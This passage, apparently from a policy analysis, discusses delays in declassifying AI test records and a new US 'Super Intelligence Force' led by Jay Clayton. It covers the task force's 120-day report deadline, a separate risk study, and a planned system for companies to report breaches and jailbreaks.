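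Delayed declassification showed that the summary had been misleading, but too late to affect the decision to go to war. For AI, the default delay of ten years would make the records nearly useless to forecasters. If capability doubled every four months, it would have doubled 30 times before the records came out. A release after six months or a year would be far more useful, particularly if officials fixed the date in advance and couldn't postpone it when the results were embarrassing. Even a partial release would let outsiders check earlier official statements against the test records and decide how far to trust later statements.

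### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The name follows his order that federal agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The group's other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

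The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its report on AI's risks and opportunities, and on the government's role, is therefore due around 12 February 2027. The president's science advisers will write a separate study of risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models. It's unclear how much of either document the public will see.

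Clayton can draw on secret intelligence about foreign AI programmes, which an ordinary regulator couldn't easily use. But his task force is supposed to assess the dangers and also keep the United States in the lead, and he has told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, sees the appointments as part of a push to treat model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. Others told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could bring the government's testers more attention and money.

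Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the task force, is building a system for companies to report breaches, jailbreaks and other incidents to the government early. Officials could then compare incidents across companies, which no outsider can do now. In 2026 the public learned of several cyberattacks involving AI models because the companies disclosed them. Companies might be less willing to disclose attacks publicly if they could report them privately, unless the government also published the number and severity of reported incidents.
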